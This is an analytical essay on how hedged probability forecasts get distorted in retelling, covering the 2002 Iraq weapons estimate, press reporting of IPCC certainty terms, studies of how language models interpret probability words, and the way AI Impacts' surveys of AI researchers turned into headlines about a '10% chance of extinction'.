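Compression can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it. If people treat 10% as a qualifier, a listener with no prior view ends up near even odds, and a skeptical one slightly below the researcher's figure. In the economic experiments, the default was about halfway between the strong and weak versions, probably because listeners knew nothing about the speakers. Many people already have opinions about AI, so their defaults probably vary much more.

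How people retell a forecast probably depends on the form of the original as well as on the listener. The anti-satellite forecast in Salmen and colleagues' experiment was two sentences long, and the probability was its main point. Numbers in such messages changed relatively little. Graeber and colleagues used spoken arguments that lasted a minute or more and ended with the speaker's confidence as a percentage, which most people left out when they retold the argument. The experiments also differed in other ways, including whether people read or listened, so the length of the message may not explain the difference. But if it does, people should be more likely to repeat "10%" from a short written post than from a long interview where a researcher describes how AI could escape human control and gives the number once.

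## What happens to hedged forecasts in summaries and news reports, written by people or by AI?

The people in those experiments retold forecasts soon after hearing them, without a script. Officials and journalists usually have the original text and time to edit, so they can copy its caveats. But they often copy only the probability word and leave out who chose it, what it means or how much evidence supported the forecast.

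### The Iraq estimate of 2002

On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the same kind of joint document as NIE-29, on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. Three days later, about a week before Congress voted on the use of force, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified "white paper" on the same subject. Its drafters took the opening summary, called the key judgments, from the classified estimate, so readers can compare the two almost line by line. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did this in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, and *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Mathews and Miller, 2004) made a similar comparison. In the table, BW stands for biological warfare.

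| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies see a nuclear purpose, but the Department of Energy thinks they probably have another use | Most "specialists" see a nuclear purpose, but "some" disagree |
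| Drone aircraft | Probably for biological weapons, though an Air Force footnote disagrees | Probably for biological weapons, in the view of "most analysts" |
| Attacks on the US | Iraq probably would attempt them if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological agents, "potentially against the US Homeland" |

Mathews and Miller count five key findings from which the drafters removed "we judge" or "we assess". The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had asked them to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author, and readers wouldn't know who "we" were. He called the change purely stylistic, and thought the heading "key judgments" already showed that everything below it was an assessment. But the drafters could have removed "we" and still expressed doubt, as the agencies' 1998 white paper had done. It used "we"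 only once, and expressed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

Here an editor thought about the words and decided they added nothing, whereas speakers in Graeber and colleagues' experiments failed to think of reliability while talking.

The drafters were more careful with "probably". In the committee's side-by-side extracts, they kept it for the size of the chemical stockpile, the purpose of the drone and the forecast that Iraq would have a nuclear weapon within the decade, and they added it to the list of chemical agents. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted forty caveats in the excerpts of the estimate that the government declassified in 2003, fifteen of them "probably", and found that other publications and statements usually omitted them.

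The chemical stockpile estimate is a case of encoding, since a numeric range became "a few hundred". That phrase fits the middle of the range, but a reader could not tell from it that the agencies thought both 100 and 500 tons were possible. Their admission that they had little specific information was also cut from the sentence.

Disagreement between the agencies became harder to see in two steps. The four agencies that analyzed intelligence from every kind of source split two to two over the aluminum tubes. But the classified estimate attributed the view that the tubes were for a nuclear program to "most agencies", because it also counted two agencies whose main job was collecting intelligence. The white paper then referred to "specialists" instead of agencies and left out that the government's nuclear experts, at the Department of Energy, were among the doubters. Officials said they never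 revealed such splits in public documents because Iraq could learn which cover stories sounded believable.

The sentence about attacks on the United States lost its conditions. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times (*Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*) that senior officials could not explain who had added the reference to the US homeland. The drafters also left out a box of confidence levels, in which the agencies had reported low confidence in their ability to predict when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. One official said that publishing those judgments would have revealed to Saddam what the agencies thought he was thinking.

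Some caveats were already missing from the classified document's key judgments. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that this section stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, although the body of the text contained caveats. A State Department analyst thought this mattered because many people read only the key judgments. *Blinders, blunders, and wars* (Gompert, Binnendijk and Lin, 2014), a RAND retrospective, describes the same pattern. In a passage quoted by Graeber and colleagues, it says that the estimate "contained several qualifiers that were dropped" from its executive summary, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command.

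Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, was nearly right when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards more danger. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, compared a CIA draft of the white paper with the published version and found that every change strengthened the charges. But Mathews and Miller list several omissions that made the white paper milder than the estimate. For example, it left out the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

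None of these comparisons measured what readers believed, so they can't show how much the missing caveats affected the vote. A member of Congress who had seen only the full, hedged wording would still have received a wrong estimate, though with more warning that it might be wrong. Nobody found the weapons after the invasion. Most analysts told the committee that more time would not have changed their basic judgments, and the committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them.

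### Defined words in the press

The UN climate panel (IPCC) defines its probability words with numbers, which the agencies in 2002 did not do for "we judge". "Likely" means a chance above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "extremely likely" above 95%. In September 2013 the panel announced that it was "extremely likely" that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century, up from "very likely" in 2007.

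In *How certain is 'certain'?*, Collins and Nerlich examined how English-language media reported this. They collected 1,906 news items that mentioned the panel in the two weeks around the announcement, and closely read the 923 that discussed the panel's certainty. Only 47 stated that the panel's terms had a defined meaning, usually in a single line. Another 225 hinted at a scale, for example by adding "95-100% probability" in brackets or by noting that the panel had been 90% sure in 2007.

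Collins and Nerlich report the total, 272, as 14% of all the items they collected, but many of those items didn't discuss certainty and so had nothing to explain. The share was 29% among the 923 that did. An earlier study by James Painter, which they cite, found explanations in 27 of 177 articles, or 15%.

Journalists often kept the phrase "extremely likely", which appeared 449 times. In 83% of cases they put it in quotation marks, and in another 13% they attributed it to the panel or to scientists. This showed readers where the phrase came from, but not that it stands for a number. The panel had made the definition easy to miss by using the phrase in the first line of its press release's main text and explaining it in the last paragraph.

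Many journalists gave the number instead. "95% certain" appeared 178 times and "95% certainty" 147 times. Both are close to what the panel meant, but "extremely likely" covers everything from 95% to 100%. Reporting the bottom of that range as the estimate can only understate the probability. If the panel's best guess was in the middle of the range, at 97.5%, then "95%" doubled the doubt from 2.5% to 5%.

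Some writers explained 95% certainty with comparisons. Collins and Nerlich found them in 42 items, half of which mentioned the harm from smoking. One newswire article reported that scientists were about as sure of man-made warming as that cigarettes kill, and that most people wouldn't board a plane with only a 95% chance of landing safely. The first comparison makes 95% sound close to proof, while the second makes it sound alarmingly low, so a reader's impression could depend on which one a local newspaper kept.

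### A chance mistaken for a share

People can also repeat a number correctly but misunderstand what it measures. After the 2013 announcement, a reader of Britain's Daily Telegraph asked whether "95 per cent certain" meant that 19 out of 20 of the panel's scientists agreed. An Australian letter-writer compared the finding to 95% of surgeons recommending an operation. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, joked that about 5% of people think Elvis is alive. Collins and Nerlich describe this as a confusion of confidence with consensus.

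The share of scientists who agree on a claim can differ greatly from how confident they are in it. If every scientist on a panel thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true, all of them agree, but their confidence is only 60%. If 95% of them are certain the claim is true and the rest are certain it is false, the average confidence is also 95%, the same as the share who accept the claim, which may be why it is easy to confuse agreement with confidence.

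Collins and Nerlich found these examples by reading and did not count how many people were confused. One of their examples may not be a mistake. In it, another letter-writer imagined 97 mechanics out of 100 agreeing about an overheating car, and may have been thinking of the separate, widely quoted finding that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming.

In an election forecast, a candidate's chance of winning can differ widely from their expected share of the vote. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate in a two-way race to get 52% of the vote, and the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The candidate loses only if the result is more than one standard deviation below the forecast, so the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide, while mistaking the 52% for the chance of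 winning makes the race look almost even.

### Is science news more certain than the science?

The Iraq white paper suggests that retelling makes claims sound more certain. Earlier studies of science journalism by Weiss and Singer (1988) and Jeanne Fahnestock also concluded that reporters remove hedges. But *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) found the opposite in a much larger sample.

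Trained annotators first rated about 1,500 scientific findings on a six-point scale for how certain they sounded. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the ratings, and its predictions correlated with them at 0.70. Counting hedges would not have been enough, because the number of hedges correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.55). For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" clearly expresses doubt but contains no hedge word on the standard list.

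Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in US news articles. They checked 70 of the matches by hand, and 63 were correct. On average, the news versions sounded less certain, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the field, the journal and how easy the text was to read.

The change varied with the kind of uncertainty. News articles were more likely to be vague about numbers, such as by writing "roughly", and to express doubt about probabilities and the size of an effect. But they were also more likely to leave out phrases such as "we suspect", which express the researchers' own doubts. The Iraq drafters did both when they wrote "a few hundred metric tons" and removed "we judge". Studying only one of these changes would be misleading, because lost doubts make reporters seem to exaggerate while rounded numbers make them seem cautious.

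Two features of the method may have affected this result. To find claims in news articles, Pei and Jurgens searched for verbs such as "find" and "conclude" and kept only the words that followed. This removed phrases like "researchers concluded that" from the news before the comparison, while "we conclude that" could remain in the abstracts. The news could therefore look less certain than it was, and reporters could seem to drop the researchers' framing more often than they did. Pei and Jurgens also compared the news with abstracts, not full papers, as they acknowledge. If scientists leave caveats out of their abstracts, as the intelligence agencies left them out of their key judgments, a news article could be more cautious than the abstract but less cautious than the paper.

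News articles also seem to even out differences in how certain their sources sound. Abstracts sounded more certain in less influential journals and when papers had more authors, but the certainty of news reports showed no clear relationship with either. Similarly, in experiments by Graeber and colleagues, listeners could barely tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones after a retelling. Some differences did remain in the news reports, which tended to sound less certain when the abstract expressed doubts about numbers.

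### What language models take from probability words

People increasingly hear about uncertain matters from AI systems, which have to interpret probability words when they read and choose them when they write. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the largest recent comparison of AI systems with human readers, covers 19 models, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B (2024) to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

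The researchers asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 words conveyed. All the models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave somewhat higher numbers. The gap was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", though this could be due to chance. When the researchers asked for an explanation as well as a number, each model's answers became more consistent, but the models disagreed more with one another.

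Models also treat "likely" and "unlikely" more like exact opposites than people do. If the words were exact opposites, the average probabilities given for them would add up to 100%. People's averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%. If the words mean the same in a sentence as they do alone, "it is unlikely to happen" suggests a chance 15 points lower than "it is likely not to happen" for people, and about 4 points lower for the models. So if a model swaps one sentence for the other while tidying a text, the meaning changes little by the models' estimates but may change more for a human reader.

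The same paper directly tests the round trip from number to word and back. The researchers gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word, then gave the word back in a separate query and asked for a number. They used 30 numbers per model and repeated each trip five times. For most models, including the most advanced ones, the final number was reasonably close to the original, but a few models did no better than chance. On average, only about three of 30 random numbers would be 10 or below, so the test provides little evidence about small risks.

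A model that uses probability words consistently can still mislead a reader. On average, models read "possible" as a 51% chance. If a model writes "possible" to mean that, a reader who takes the word to mean a chance near zero will be off by almost 50 percentage points.

Models' own beliefs can distort how they read someone else's forecast. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes 2024 experiments in which Belem and colleagues showed models statements that a speaker had called "likely", "possible" and so on. The models inferred a higher probability when they believed the statement than when they thought it false. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models. The newer comparison used words on their own, so it can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

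### What a model's own "possible" is worth

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reach a less favorable conclusion about how closely models match people. They built a table of 115 expressions with the average number people give each one. They then had models answer questions in mathematics, medicine and science, expressing their uncertainty in words, and used the table to turn those words into numbers. A model that uses words as people do should express more doubt in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

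The tests mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from August 2025, both well behind current models. The human table predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's words predicted its errors better than two standard methods that don't rely on what the model writes about its confidence. But on a set of school mathematics problems, its words predicted errors worse than chance. Two small Llama models used fewer different expressions and tended to sound overconfident.

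Duan and colleagues then set aside the human table and calculated the number for each word that best predicted whether the model's answers were right. These numbers differed substantially from people's. For example, "possible" often indicated much less uncertainty when it came from the model than when it comes from people.

This is consistent with the closer match in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, because the two papers measure different things. That paper asks a model what a word means, while the other checks how often the model is right when it uses the word. On easy questions the two measures will differ even for a speaker who uses the words in their ordinary sense, because someone who gets nearly everything right will usually be right after saying "possible" too.

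The method of Duan and colleagues offers a way to translate an unfamiliar speaker's words into numbers, if the speaker has answered many questions whose answers are known. Eikema and colleagues trained models to choose words that match people's average readings of them. Another language model then scored how decisive each claim sounded, on a scale based on the same human averages. A good score therefore shows that one model's hedges fit another model's reading of those averages, but actual readers could still take different numbers from the hedges.

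### Which changes do people and machines share?

"Possible" produces the most disagreement among the 19 models, as it does among people. The models' and people's own beliefs also affect how they interpret what a speaker means.

Other changes, such as leaving out an agency's dissent, dropping a forecast's conditions or mistaking a share of scientists for a probability, have turned up only in human retelling. The tests of AI models described here could not have detected these changes because they used single words or exam answers, which contained no such details. None of the tests involved summarizing a hedged report, which would be the closest equivalent of the Iraq white paper. They therefore can't show whether AI summaries are safer or riskier than human ones.

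When many people hear the same forecast, it probably matters whether they hear it from different journalists or from a single AI model. Journalists read "possible" in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel across newspapers. A single AI model may answer millions of people, and if it treats "unlikely" as a probability a few points too high, it will tend to pass the same bias on to all of them.

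## How did surveys of AI researchers become "a 10% chance of extinction"?

People often claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Only 162 people answered the question closest to the claim, and that question also covered outcomes short of extinction. A different group of respondents answered a nearly identical question, and their median answer was 5% rather than 10%.

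### Two questions, two answers

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They received 738 responses, some incomplete. In the questionnaire, AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked participants only for their "current best guesses".

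One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it a 0% chance.

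"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so the researchers added two questions to find out what people had in mind. Each went to a different random group:

- 149 people estimated the chance that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median was 5%.
- 162 people gave the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Their median was 10%.

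Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could lead to this outcome, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since different people answered each question. It also suggested the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely a scenario is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A named cause makes a disaster easier to picture, so people may rate it as more probable.

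Most people answer these questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Grace noted at the time that the median was close to the boundary between the 5% and 10% answers. With 162 people, the share who answered 10% or more has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way from sampling alone.

### The first summary

The wording was first shortened the day after the survey closed, when Grace (2022) gave the result as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%" in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* She called the outcome "x-risk" (existential risk) for the question about losing control and "human extinction" for the general question, and put the full wording in footnotes.

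One reader objected to this in the comments. The reader was not surprised at first that the number for existential risk was higher, since existential risk is a broader category than extinction. Only from the exact questions could the reader tell that both terms meant the same outcome. Grace's summary was accurate for anyone who opened the footnotes, but someone who copied the sentence without them would appear to be giving estimates for two different events.

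### Half the engineers on the airplane

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, brought the claim to a much larger audience in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone, then introduced the survey as the source of the comparison.

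Harris and Raskin had used the figure in a talk earlier that month, and the physicist Max Tegmark used it in Time in April. The table compares their versions with the survey question whose median answer was 10%.

| Version | Whose estimate | Cause | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | At least half of 162 respondents | Human inability to control AI | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% or more |
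| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers | Inability to control AI | Extinction | 10% or more |
| Essay by Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" people surveyed | Future AI systems | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% or more |
| Their airplane comparison | Half the engineers | Not stated | Death of everyone aboard | 10% |
| Tegmark's essay | Half of AI researchers | AI | Extinction | 10% or more |

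The essay by Harari and colleagues kept disempowerment, in brackets, where the talk had mentioned only extinction. But it dropped "inability to control", which the talk had kept, so its sentence describes the survey's general question, for which the median was 5%. None of the versions mentioned the 5%. The talk and Tegmark's essay also attributed the respondents' views to AI researchers in general, although only 17% of the people contacted had replied. Harari and colleagues described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers, not their employers.

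The writers may have been thinking of the 48% who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. In that case "half" is nearly right, and the sample is larger (559 answers). But those answers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and none of the versions included that condition.

A median of 10% also means that at least half of the group answered 10% or less. "Half of researchers put the risk at 10% or lower" would have been just as accurate, though it sounds reassuring. When someone leaves out "half of researchers", the claim becomes "a 10% chance of extinction", which sounds like a finding about the world rather than about researchers' opinions.

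The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the airplane comparison "wildly misleading", arguing that flight safety is based on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa, 2023). An aircraft engineer who warned of a 10% chance of a crash would normally have found a specific fault, whereas the survey respondents were guessing, as the questionnaire had asked them to.

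The comparison also omits the potential benefits of advanced AI. A passenger who refuses to board only misses a trip, but the same respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely good" outcome from advanced AI and 14% to an extremely bad one. The comparison is right that a 10% chance of everyone's death is far too high to ignore, even though 10% sounds small, but this doesn't settle whether the survey supports the 10% figure.

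### The "5% chance" headlines

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, this time surveying authors from six publication venues instead of two. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people with working email addresses. The researchers also added a version of the extinction question with a 100-year time span. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025.

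| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 19%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If answers to the second question were about as spread out, the 3.2-point gap between the two means would be nearly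 three times its standard error. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain why people again gave higher numbers when the question named a cause.

The preprint of these results led to many headlines in January 2024. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as the researchers' shared view, although they disagreed widely. The article's first sentence said there was a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity. This combined the cause from one question with the number from another. The median for the question about losing control was 10%.

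FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept "at least" in the headline but dropped it in the text, where almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". Those respondents had given a chance of 5% or more. FOX 9's sentence also contains both a share of people and a probability, which readers can easily confuse, as some did with the climate panel's 95%. The text mentioned "other AI related outcomes" besides extinction but didn't specify them.

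IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quoted the survey question in full but called the 5% median the "mean". The mean was about three times as high. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) wrote that experts "only offered an average estimate of 5%", then asked whether 5% was good or bad. The word "only" makes the same number sound more reassuring.

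The mean answer in the same survey was much higher than the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which keeps the question's time span but leaves out disempowerment. The median answer to that question was 5%, so a reader who saw both this paper and the Gizmodo headline might think researchers had nearly tripled their estimate.

A short retelling can still be accurate. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept both the threshold and the condition that very advanced AI exists, although it reduced the range of bad outcomes to extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) was more accurate. It reported in one sentence that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely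 bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI can outperform humans at every task. The paper argues for halting the race to superintelligence, so a simpler and more frightening version would clearly have helped its case.

The choice of statistic also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

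### "At least 10%" or "more than 10%"?

Grace and colleagues also word the threshold inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that 38% to 51% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the results, they write that 41% to 51% estimated "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. In the discussion, they use "at least" again.

The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose. Anyone who answered exactly 10% belongs in the first group but not the second.

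The published median for the question about losing control shows that "at least 10%" is correct, rather than "more than 10%". If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would also be more than 10%, but it was exactly 10%. The 51% must therefore include people who answered 10%. "At least" is almost certainly correct for the other questions too, since the results are reported together.

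Both versions spread. IFLScience quoted the passage with "greater than". DailyAI wrote "at least a 10% chance" directly above an embedded post in which AI Impacts said that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%".

The survey also defined some probability words. In a question about whether AI systems would be able to explain their decisions by 2028, "very unlikely" meant below 10% and "unlikely" meant 10–40%. By that scale, the median respondent thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. A newspaper could have used that as its headline and cited the survey's definition, and its readers would have come away with the opposite impression from those who saw "5% chance of human extinction".

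As AI Impacts shows, another question in the same survey used different ranges, with "quite unlikely" for 0–20% and "unlikely" for 21–40%. A 15% chance would be "quite unlikely" on this scale and "unlikely" on the other. Participants saw the numbers next to the words, so the difference probably didn't confuse them, but it could confuse someone who quotes only the word.

### Who answered?

Some critics thought that most respondents had skipped the extinction questions, since only 149 of the 738 people surveyed in 2022 answered one of them and 162 answered the other. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the researchers deliberately gave most questions to a random fraction of participants. In 2023, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it, and nearly everyone answered one of the three extinction questions. Random selection makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

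Grace also responds to the suspicion that unconcerned people quit the survey partway through. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished it. She calculates that even if those who quit had all been the least worried, the medians for both types of question would still be 5%.

Her defense is weaker for the 2022 survey, the source of the claim about half of researchers, because only 73% of respondents finished it. If the other 27% had all been less worried than everyone who finished, the true median would be the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. That assumption is extreme, and the similar medians in 2023 suggest that dropouts had little effect.

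More than four in five of the people contacted never replied, possibly for reasons related to their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer such emails from strangers. She suggested that the survey would attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

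Mitchell was partly right about seniority. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But seniority had little effect on the answers. Of all participants, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with more than 10,000. The clearest difference was among people with at least 20 years in their field, 48.0% of whom gave it at least a 5% chance.

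The researchers described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part, to avoid attracting people who were already worried. Grace's best evidence that this worked is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Activists can't have produced that figure, but skeptics like Dietterich may still have stayed away. When AI Impacts asked people who had declined the 2024 survey why, only 12 replied. Two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

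Critics also questioned the survey's funding, some of which came from organizations that promote work on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please the funders. She adds that much of the money is used to pay participants in order to reduce bias.

More fundamentally, Dietterich doubted that most participants had carried out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace agrees that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but thinks they are still useful because people had often assumed that nobody who works on AI was worried about extinction. The survey disproves that assumption but gives much weaker support to any particular number, so a headline that reports only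 the number leaves out the better-supported finding.

### How wording changes the numbers

Forecasts of AI progress show how much a question's wording can matter. In 2023 the researchers asked some participants how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asked others for the chance after a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and when they could do every occupation better. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

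The extinction questions produced much more similar answers, but all the answers were given as percentages. Grace and colleagues describe a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates gave nearly a million times lower estimates of existential risk from AI when they first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

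This result could mean that people who write "5%" are only trying to say "a small chance". They may think in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and choose one near the bottom. If so, the survey misrepresented their opinions when they converted them to numbers, before any journalist saw the results.

Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many participants also gave 10% or more, and those answers are very unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny fraction. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably encountered other small probabilities, gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had thought about it less.

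These are good arguments against a million-fold error among AI researchers, who are used to numbers. They are less convincing against a smaller error, such as writing 5% for a belief closer to 1%. The experiment also introduced the "1 in X" format and the lightning example together, so the example may have lowered the estimates more than the format did. The lower estimates aren't necessarily better, because people who have just read about lightning may pick a number close to that example only because it is fresh in their minds.

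Grace also accepts the criticism that the wording combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which made it impossible to tell how much of the probability belongs to each. Some participants' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction", as her own 2022 summary did, can mislead, partly because the two outcomes bring different causes to mind.

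### Other people, other questions

A 2022 forecasting tournament asked only about extinction and set a deadline of 2100. Grace and colleagues report these median estimates, from Karger and colleagues, of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
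| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

All four groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain why the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters have been unusually accurate on short-term questions about world politics, but that doesn't show they can forecast a new technology over decades. The AI experts know the technology better, but their median is very uncertain because its margin is wide. Neither group's figure contradicts the AI Impacts surveys, which also counted disempowerment and, in most versions, set no deadline.

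Some surveys use words instead of numbers. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI "could" cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of these, 36% agreed. Someone who put the chance at 1% could agree while someone who put it at 10% disagreed, so the result can't be compared with a median probability, though a careless reader could retell it as a 36% chance of catastrophe.

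Asking different people can change the answer even more than rewording the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they were surveyed more than two years after the researchers. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question had an added condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

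AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half of whom favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That policy view doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction, since a researcher might want to slow development because of a 2% risk of extinction or because of job losses.

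### Now AI models answer "10%" too

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median for the same question. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including published surveys. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The familiar claim about "at least 10%", the survey's higher means and the many estimates by well-known individuals may all have influenced the models, but the study can't separate their effects.

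Copying doesn't obviously explain all of the results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models base their answers partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but the data don't show that they do.

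A person who asks a chatbot about the risk is therefore likely to get a number near 10%, whichever model they use. If they ask several chatbots, they could easily conclude that the matter is settled, because they wouldn't see the disagreement they would soon notice if they asked several of the surveyed researchers. They might also count each answer as new evidence, even if all the answers come from the same few surveys.

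## What happens when one person's estimate of AI catastrophe becomes a headline?

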